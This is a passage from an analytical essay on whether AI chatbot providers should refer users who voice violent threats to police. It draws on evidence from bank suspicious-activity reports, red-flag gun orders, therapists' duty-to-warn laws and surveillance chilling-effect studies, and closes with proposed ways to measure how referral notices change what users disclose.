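### Why banks report too much

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks and some other businesses to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or another crime. A bank can face a very large fine for missing a criminal but normally faces no consequences for reporting an innocent customer, because federal law protects it from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer.

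Let *q* be the chance that a customer turns out to be a criminal and that regulators then punish the bank for its silence. Let *F* be the fine and *k* the cost of writing a report. A bank that considers only its own money will report the customer if

*q* × *F* > *k*

If a report costs $200 and the fine would be $10 million, the bank should report anyone for whom *q* is above one in 50,000. Unlike the formula for how sure a provider should be, the bank's version leaves out the harm to an innocent person.

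Filing reports to protect the bank is called defensive reporting. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that very high fines can make the reports less useful, because investigators can no longer tell which customers the bank really suspects. To ease the pressure a little, regulators reminded banks in October 2025 that they need not document each decision not to file.

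According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties, almost all of it on TD Bank. The growth in reports is consistent with businesses filing them to avoid penalties, but more crime or better detection could also explain it.

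The reports are useful to some investigators. In 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases connected to reports under the Act, and courts convicted 2,795 people in such cases. These totals include cases connected to automatic reports of large cash transactions, and the reports did not necessarily start the cases. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, found at least one report about the main subject in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, but only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report.

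Bank reports therefore serve mainly as an archive that investigators search once they suspect someone. Officials searched it more than 63.9 million times in 2025. This can work for fraud, which leaves a trail over several years, but it would do little to protect a woman whose former partner plans to attack her on Friday. An archive of millions of angry chats would also intrude on privacy much more than an archive of bank transfers.

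Banks probably never hear back about most of their reports. In a 2018 study, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that a median of about 4 per cent of its members' reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure doesn't measure how many reports were useful, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. GAO (2024), Congress's auditor, found stronger evidence of waste in the separate reports on large cash transactions. It concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without making the rest less useful to law enforcement.

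If legislators fined AI companies for each attacker they failed to report, the companies would have a reason to report nearly everyone who frightened a reviewer. OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in a quarter are few enough for police forces to investigate, but a few million would be too many.

### Taking guns away for a while

Courts in 22 American states can issue an extreme risk protection order, often called a red flag order, against someone who seems likely to shoot himself or another person. The order bars him from having or buying guns. The police usually ask for it, although some states also let relatives, partners, doctors or teachers do so.

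Barnard, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states*, describe a two-stage procedure for gun-removal orders. A judge first reviews the evidence, typically without the person present, and can issue a temporary order at once. The court then holds a hearing, typically 4 to 21 days later, where the person can respond and have a lawyer, though most states don't pay for one. A final order usually requires clear and convincing evidence, the standard the Supreme Court set for psychiatric commitment. A few states, including Washington and Massachusetts, require only that the danger be more likely than not, according to Rochford and Ashok (2026), in *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*. In most states the final order lasts up to a year.

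Barnard and colleagues examined 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. About half mentioned a threat of violence against someone else, and 44 per cent mentioned suicidal threats, plans or thoughts. In the three states with complete records, judges granted 89 per cent of the temporary orders. Of the cases that reached a final hearing, 77.5 per cent ended in an order, including some that the person accepted. The share ranged from 51 per cent in Connecticut to 94 per cent in Florida. Florida's high rate could mean that its police bring only strong cases or that its judges rarely question them. Elsewhere, many people got their guns back after a few weeks because a court heard their side.

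The best evidence of benefit concerns suicide. Nobody can observe a suicide that didn't happen, so researchers estimate the number indirectly. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, did this for 762 people in Connecticut who had been subject to orders:

1. Twenty-one of the 762 had killed themselves. Dividing the deaths from each method by the share of attempts with that method that are fatal gives about 187 attempts.
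2. Among male handgun owners in California, an estimated 28 per cent of attempts involve a gun. If the 762 had kept their guns, about 52 of the 187 attempts would have done so.
3. Around 90 per cent of attempts with a gun are fatal, so about 47 of those 52 people would have died. The other attempts would have added about 8 deaths, making 55.
4. The orders therefore prevented about 34 deaths (55 − 21), or one for every 22 orders.

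An earlier study of the same people estimated one suicide prevented for every ten people, mainly because it assumed that 70 per cent of attempts would have involved a gun. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 4,583 people and estimated one for every 17 or 23, depending on the assumption. Among people whose petitions documented a concern about suicide, the estimate was one for every 13 or 18.

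These estimates all assume that people would have made the same number of attempts without an order, which nobody has tested. If the estimates are roughly right and 22 orders save one life, an order does more good than harm unless losing one's guns for up to a year is more than about a twentieth as bad as dying.

Studies of whole populations are less clear. Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, estimated that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides in four states. But the fall they found was statistically significant only in the first year after each law passed, when it was 3.79 deaths per 100,000 people. The average rate in those counties was 2.1, so for that estimate to be right, the rate would have had to nearly triple without the laws. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners*,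 a study of Californians, found a modest benefit that could have been due to chance. RAND still rates the evidence on suicide as "limited" in its 2026 review, according to We Are The Mighty.

### Threatened shootings

Gun-removal orders meant to prevent violence against others are closer to the man's case, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Trace (2024) reported that RAND considered the research too limited to say with confidence whether gun-removal laws reduce mass shootings or gun homicides.

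Zeoli, Frattaroli and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme risk protection orders in response to threats of multiple victim/mass shooting*, found 662 cases in six states in which someone had threatened to kill at least three people. Schools were the most common target. Judges granted 93 per cent of the temporary orders and 84 per cent of the final ones that reached a hearing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how many shootings would otherwise have taken place. Perfectly effective orders would have prevented six or seven mass shootings if one in 100 of these people would have attacked, but may have prevented none if the rate was one in 1,000.

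Among 679 Californians subject to gun-removal orders, arrests for violent crime were 71 per cent lower while the orders were in force than in the six months before, and they stayed low after the orders expired, according to UC Davis Health's *Data suggests ‘red flag’ laws are linked to sustained reductions in arrests* (2026). But courts issue these orders when people are at their worst, and some of the crises behind them began with an arrest. Many people would have calmed down without an order, and the study had no comparison group that could separate that from the effect of losing their guns.

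For each of ten states with gun-removal laws, Rochford and Ashok combined states without such laws into a composite that had similar gun violence before the law took effect, then compared the two afterwards. Gun violence fell significantly in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, largely because there were fewer non-fatal assaults. They found no change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington, and in the other four states the composite matched too poorly to be informative. The falls were so large that Rochford and Ashok suspected something besides the orders had contributed.

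Serving a gun-removal order can also get someone killed, and even a judge who decides the case carefully may have little control over what happens when police arrive. In November 2018, police in Maryland went to Gary Willis's home soon after five in the morning to serve one. He answered the door with a gun in his hand, and an officer shot him dead during the struggle that followed.

### Which safeguards seem to work

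| System | Trigger | Reviewer | What follows | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School monitoring | Words or images on a school account or device | School staff, sometimes the police almost at once | A talk, discipline, psychiatric examination or arrest | With the school, or in court after an arrest |
| Child abuse reporting | A known image, a suspicious new one, or suspected enticement or trafficking | Software or company staff, then NCMEC and the police | A report, often a lost account, possibly prosecution | An appeal to the company, or a trial |
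| Bank reporting | A suspicious transaction | Bank staff, then any investigator who searches for it | A secret record, sometimes a closed account | Almost none, since the bank may not reveal the report |
| Gun-removal order | Behaviour that suggests a danger to oneself or others | A judge | Temporary loss of guns | A hearing, typically within three weeks |

Nobody has measured the harm to innocent people in all four systems on the same scale, so any ranking involves judgement. Gun-removal orders seem to have the best safeguards. A judge rather than the police weighs the evidence, the person can respond to it, and the order ends unless the state obtains a new one. The order also removes the means of doing harm while leaving the person free, so someone wrongly subjected to one still has their job, home and email.

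A human reviewer can repeat the software's mistake, as one did in the Instagram user's case, but someone who can ask the person what they meant has a better chance of catching it. The Tennessee girl's teachers could have asked her and found out within minutes. No reviewer at an AI company could do that, so a school's failure to ask is harder to excuse than an AI company's.

Providers could copy some of these safeguards without a new law. A warning flag could expire after a fixed period unless the user writes something else alarming. If the police clear a user, the provider could reopen his account or give him a copy of his data, which would have spared the San Francisco father much of his loss.

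The comparison with chatbots has limits. Possessing an illegal image is a crime in itself, whereas most violent messages to a chatbot are lawful. Schools are responsible for children and can speak to their parents. A bank sees what a customer has done with his money, but a chatbot provider often has only a user's account of himself. But a chatbot can talk to the user for hours, which no bank or hash list can do, and a conversation may contain much better evidence than a single flagged sentence.

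The systems can also work together. At stage C, the provider can't request a gun-removal order itself, because none of the six states that Barnard and colleagues studied lets a technology company do so. The police could, after checking whether the man's story is true. In most of those states, an order could stop him from buying a gun even if he had invented the one he described. In some, his former partner could also petition if somebody warned her. She might also be able to seek a domestic violence restraining order, which every state offers. We Are The Mighty reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that banning people under such orders from having guns reduces killings by partners, and stronger evidence where the law makes them hand over their guns.

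## Whether people say less when they may be reported

In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark predicted that patients would confide less if their therapists might have to report them. Chatbot users who fear a report could also give up lawful speech, reading or requests for help. This chilling effect would harm privacy and freedom, and it could also lead to deaths. The model can't calm the man in the example down if he keeps his rage to himself at stage A, and nobody can warn his former partner if he never mentions the gun at stage C.

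A reporting policy could therefore prevent fewer attacks than having no policy. Let *t* be the share of attacks that the assistant prevents just by talking to would-be attackers, and *r* the share prevented when the provider also refers them. Let *s* be the share of would-be attackers who write enough to trigger a referral. The policy does more harm than good if the share of would-be attackers who stop confiding is greater than

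*c\** = 1 − *t* / (*t* + *s* × (*r* − *t*))

This example uses the earlier invented figures of 20 per cent for *t* and 50 per cent for *r*. If every would-be attacker writes enough to trigger a referral, the policy helps unless more than 60 per cent of them stop confiding. If only one in ten does, the policy raises the share of attacks prevented only from 20 to 23 per cent, and that gain disappears if more than 13 per cent of would-be attackers stop confiding. Nobody has measured *t*, but the example shows that when a provider refers few people, the policy can do more harm than good even if it deters only a small share of them from confiding.

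### Homicides after states imposed a duty to warn

The economist Griffin Edwards produced the best-known evidence that a reporting duty can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent. His doctoral thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), sets out an earlier version in full.

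American states adopted these duties in different years, so Edwards could compare homicide in each state before and after its law changed, using the other states to allow for national trends. He used 1,114 yearly observations from 1981 to 2003 and adjusted for unemployment, police spending, crack cocaine and many other factors. He estimated that the duties increased homicide by 5.8 per cent if a law counts from the year it passed, and by 4.5 per cent if it counts from the year after. The margin of error on the larger figure runs from roughly zero to 12 per cent. When he left out killings by strangers, which a therapist could seldom have warned about, the increase was 10 to 13 per cent. Laws that merely allowed therapists to warn had no detectable effect.

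There are several reasons to doubt the result. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by patients would have had to rise by half to raise total homicides by 5 per cent. He replies that the affected group is larger because it includes people the laws discouraged from seeking treatment.

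Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, note that Edwards counted 33 in a 2012 review, while an earlier survey counted 27. They attribute the difference partly to states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had only suggested that they would impose a duty. Edwards included these states in his main estimate, but when he analysed them separately, killings by non-strangers there had fallen by about 16 per cent. If the duty had a real effect, that effect should not reverse direction in states where the duty was only likely.

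Edwards also checked whether the laws seemed to affect crimes they shouldn't affect. He found no more links between the laws and car theft, larceny or robbery than chance would produce. He reports the same for manslaughter, but the thesis's main manslaughter table repeats almost every figure from the homicide table, apparently by mistake. A second version of the manslaughter table, which dates the laws from lower-court rulings, shows no clear effect.

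This kind of study has misled researchers before. According to *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* (2024), a 1997 study that compared states in a similar way found that laws making it easier to carry a gun reduced crime, but later research with longer records points to an increase. Edwards's estimate may also have changed since an early draft, for which Behar (2010) gives a much higher figure in the blog post *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. No replication of Edwards's study seems to have been published.

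Even if the increase is real, Edwards can't say what caused it. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided therapy, but therapists may also have turned risky patients away. In surveys he cites, a quarter of therapists in 1978 and 60 per cent in 1993 thought patients had become more reluctant to talk, but he points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate. If therapists caused the harm by avoiding difficult patients, the lesson for an AI company would be to make sure its model still talks to angry people.

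The study makes it plausible that mandatory reporting can backfire, but its results are too fragile to establish the size of the effect. It also doesn't show that optional reporting is safe, because its estimate for permissive laws is too imprecise to rule out a 10 per cent increase.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the revelations to test whether people avoid lawful reading when they think the government is watching. He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, including "car bomb" and "jihad", before and after June 2013. According to Citizen Lab's summary, also titled *Chilling Effects* (2016), views fell by nearly 30 per cent, and by more for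 topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

Interest in terrorism also follows the news, so some of the fall may have been curiosity fading after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. That is a weaker explanation for why views of sensitive topics fell more. Page views don't identify readers, so the study can't show who stopped reading or why.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) studied Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, because the change was small. Priceonomics adds that users abroad also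 cut back on personally embarrassing searches, but Americans did not. This suggests that Americans specifically feared the government, but such a fear doesn't explain why users abroad cut back on embarrassing searches.

Self-reports suggest less change than search data. In Germany, only a minority of internet users reported in 2013 that they had changed how they manage their personal data. Both can be right, because total searches can fall by a tenth even if nine people in ten search as much as before. People may also censor themselves without noticing.

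These studies are evidence that news about monitoring can change what people do online, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on chatbot users. Snowden revealed a vast secret programme, whereas a company can tell users in advance when it will report them. Staying silent may also do more harm than skipping an encyclopedia article, because a user who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose the only conversation that could have changed his mind.

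### What patients hide from clinicians

Research on suicidal patients comes closer to that kind of conversation, because these patients may also fear what a listener will do. *When the clinician becomes the manager* describes a study of therapy clients who had concealed their suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

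In *Non-disclosing youth*, 133 young people (25.9 per cent) gave worries about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. But 15.6 per cent expected the thoughts to pass, so a promise of secrecy wouldn't have persuaded everyone to speak.

Some patients disclose only part of the truth. One woman in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around childbirth, told her therapist that she had such thoughts but not that she was close to acting on them. If the man did the same, he might keep complaining about his former partner but not mention the gun or Friday. The model could still try to calm him, but reviewers would see only stage A.

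Uncertainty about the reporting rules seems to make the fear worse. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from her university counsellor because she didn't know the state's reporting laws. Clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, who treat people with military ties, explain that a suicidal thought doesn't automatically lead to hospitalization, and they clarify what would. They think this is useful, but nobody compared clients who heard the explanation with clients who didn't.

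How a therapist gives a warning may matter too. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that the warning had helped their relationship or left it unchanged. Warnings that surprised the patient damaged the relationship. A provider often can't safely discuss a warning beforehand at stage C, but its model can explain the rule to the man at stage A.

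People with violent thoughts may be more guarded than suicidal patients, since they risk prison as well as hospital. They may also want help less. So although the clinical studies show that fear of forced intervention keeps some people in danger from speaking, they can't show what proportion of would-be attackers would stay silent for the same reason.

### What people tell chatbots

Many people confide in chatbots because they think no human is listening. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them. Only 25 per cent of respondents knew that the government can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and the figures are approximate because the company did not weight the answers of its 1,944 respondents (PPC Land, *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, 2026).

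Fear of other people's reactions is a common reason for confiding in a chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found that, among people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 33 per cent feared human judgement and 26 per cent did not want to burden anyone. One young woman in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* used ChatGPT because she was angry and wanted somewhere to vent. If users like her expected a stranger to read their words and perhaps call the police, the chatbot would lose much of its appeal.

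Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82 per cent considered such conversations sensitive, yet 47 per cent discussed their health with ChatGPT. People who already accept that risk might not say much less if they learned that users are, on rare occasions, reported to the police. But they may be thinking of advertisers and hackers, and a visit from the police is much more frightening.

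Tran and colleagues also gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their chats, randomly varying the recipient, the purpose and five other details. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. Neither a government recipient nor the purpose of fighting terrorism made a significant difference. A police referral identifies the user and usually happens without specific consent, so these users would probably dislike it. But no scenario described a particular person whose life was in danger, and they might have answered differently if one had.

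None of these surveys asked directly whether users would accept a referral for a threat against someone else. The closest evidence is about people's own crises. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. If potential attackers feel the same way, the people it is most important for a referral policy to reach will be the most likely to avoid it.

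Few researchers have tested whether a notice changes what people write. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a privacy panel had made them more cautious, but the study didn't follow up to check whether they were. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing firm Exploding Topics, 65.8 per cent said privacy concerns would not make them use AI less. Most people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy, and almost all shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic. A warm reply might therefore affect what people share more than a notice they read weeks earlier.

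*Disclose with Care* (2026) measured what people actually revealed. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive subject, and some of them could then edit the transcript. Those who had an AI tool to help them edit left in fewer identifying details, but their answers were just as useful to the researchers. People can therefore protect their privacy without falling silent, but a cautious user might also remove details that a provider would need to prevent violence, such as the name of the woman he is threatening.

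### The case for a narrow, well-publicised rule

A defender of referrals could argue that a narrow rule would frighten almost nobody. OpenAI refers about one in four million weekly users each quarter, and a user who knew that figure and the criteria would have little reason to censor an angry message. Some students and patients stayed silent because they didn't know the rules, which supports this argument.

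No major company has such a rule yet, since none of the six that Cheon and colleagues studied publishes which facts decide a referral. Users are therefore more likely to learn about referrals from the news, and a headline about a woman whose "diary" led to her arrest makes the criteria for referral seem broader than they are, judging by the numbers.

Fear of a report is useful when it deters requests for help with planning, as the defender might add. If the man doesn't ask where his former partner works, he may not find out, and she is safer. But if he only stops mentioning the gun, he still has it. He could also ask a model running on his own computer, which no company monitors. A good rule would discourage stage B questions without discouraging stage A confessions, so the provider should say plainly that it doesn't report people for being angry, and keep to that.

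### Who would fall silent

Almost everyone who becomes more guarded will be harmless, because almost all users are. In the earlier example of 100 million users, a rule that silenced 1 per cent of them would silence a million people, about one of whom would have attacked someone.

The possibility of being reported would burden some users more than others. A crime novelist or a researcher studying extremism can explain a violent question, and mainly loses time and useful material. An abused woman who writes that she wishes her husband were dead has more to lose, especially if he reads her messages and she can safely confide only in the chatbot.

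People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have unwanted thoughts of stabbing a partner or drowning a baby. These thoughts horrify them and are not plans. An AI assistant that recognises the condition can tell them it is treatable, but only if they dare to describe the thoughts. They tend to overestimate the danger they pose, so even a narrow reporting rule may scare them.

A referral to the police may be both more frightening and more dangerous for people who already distrust them. An immigrant may fear deportation, and a man whose neighbours have had violent encounters with officers may expect one himself. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes similar worries among women who ask chatbots about reproductive health and fear prosecution. A rule limited to threats of violence wouldn't apply to these women, but they may not trust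 a company to keep it that narrow. If people in such groups stop confiding in the assistant, the provider will also hear less from those among them who do need to be stopped, and from those who fear becoming their victims.

### How to measure the effect

A provider could run the most informative study itself. It would apply the same referral policy to all users but randomly vary what it tells them: a link to the policy, a vague notice that staff may review chats, or a short statement of the actual rule with examples. Software would then count how many users in each group expressed anger, described violent thoughts or asked for operational help, and staff would not read the chats. More people might hold back after seeing the vague notice than after seeing the precise one, which would be a strong reason to publish the criteria.

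If one user in 1,000 writes about hurting someone in a given month, the provider would need about 1.5 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one-tenth. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but not for a university laboratory. A laboratory experiment the size of *Disclose with Care*, with three groups of about 63, could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more. Researchers could still ask volunteers about their angriest moments and compare what they reveal under each notice.

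Outside researchers could also use recent events, if companies gave them anonymous totals. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced its 200-odd referrals and promised stricter limits on violent conversations. Those limits were to begin over the following weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Researchers could compare ChatGPT with its competitors in the days between the announcement and the new limits. They could do the same for Claude around 5 October, when Wilkins and others reported the Florida arrest. But users of other chatbots read the news too, so the comparison might understate the effect.

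A fall in alarming messages would be hard to interpret on its own, because people might be calmer, or they might be confiding in another chatbot or in nobody. Independent researchers should also survey a random sample from each group, under a promise of confidentiality, and ask whether they had wanted to talk about violent thoughts but held back. The survey could also show whether people who hold back turn to a friend or a crisis line instead.
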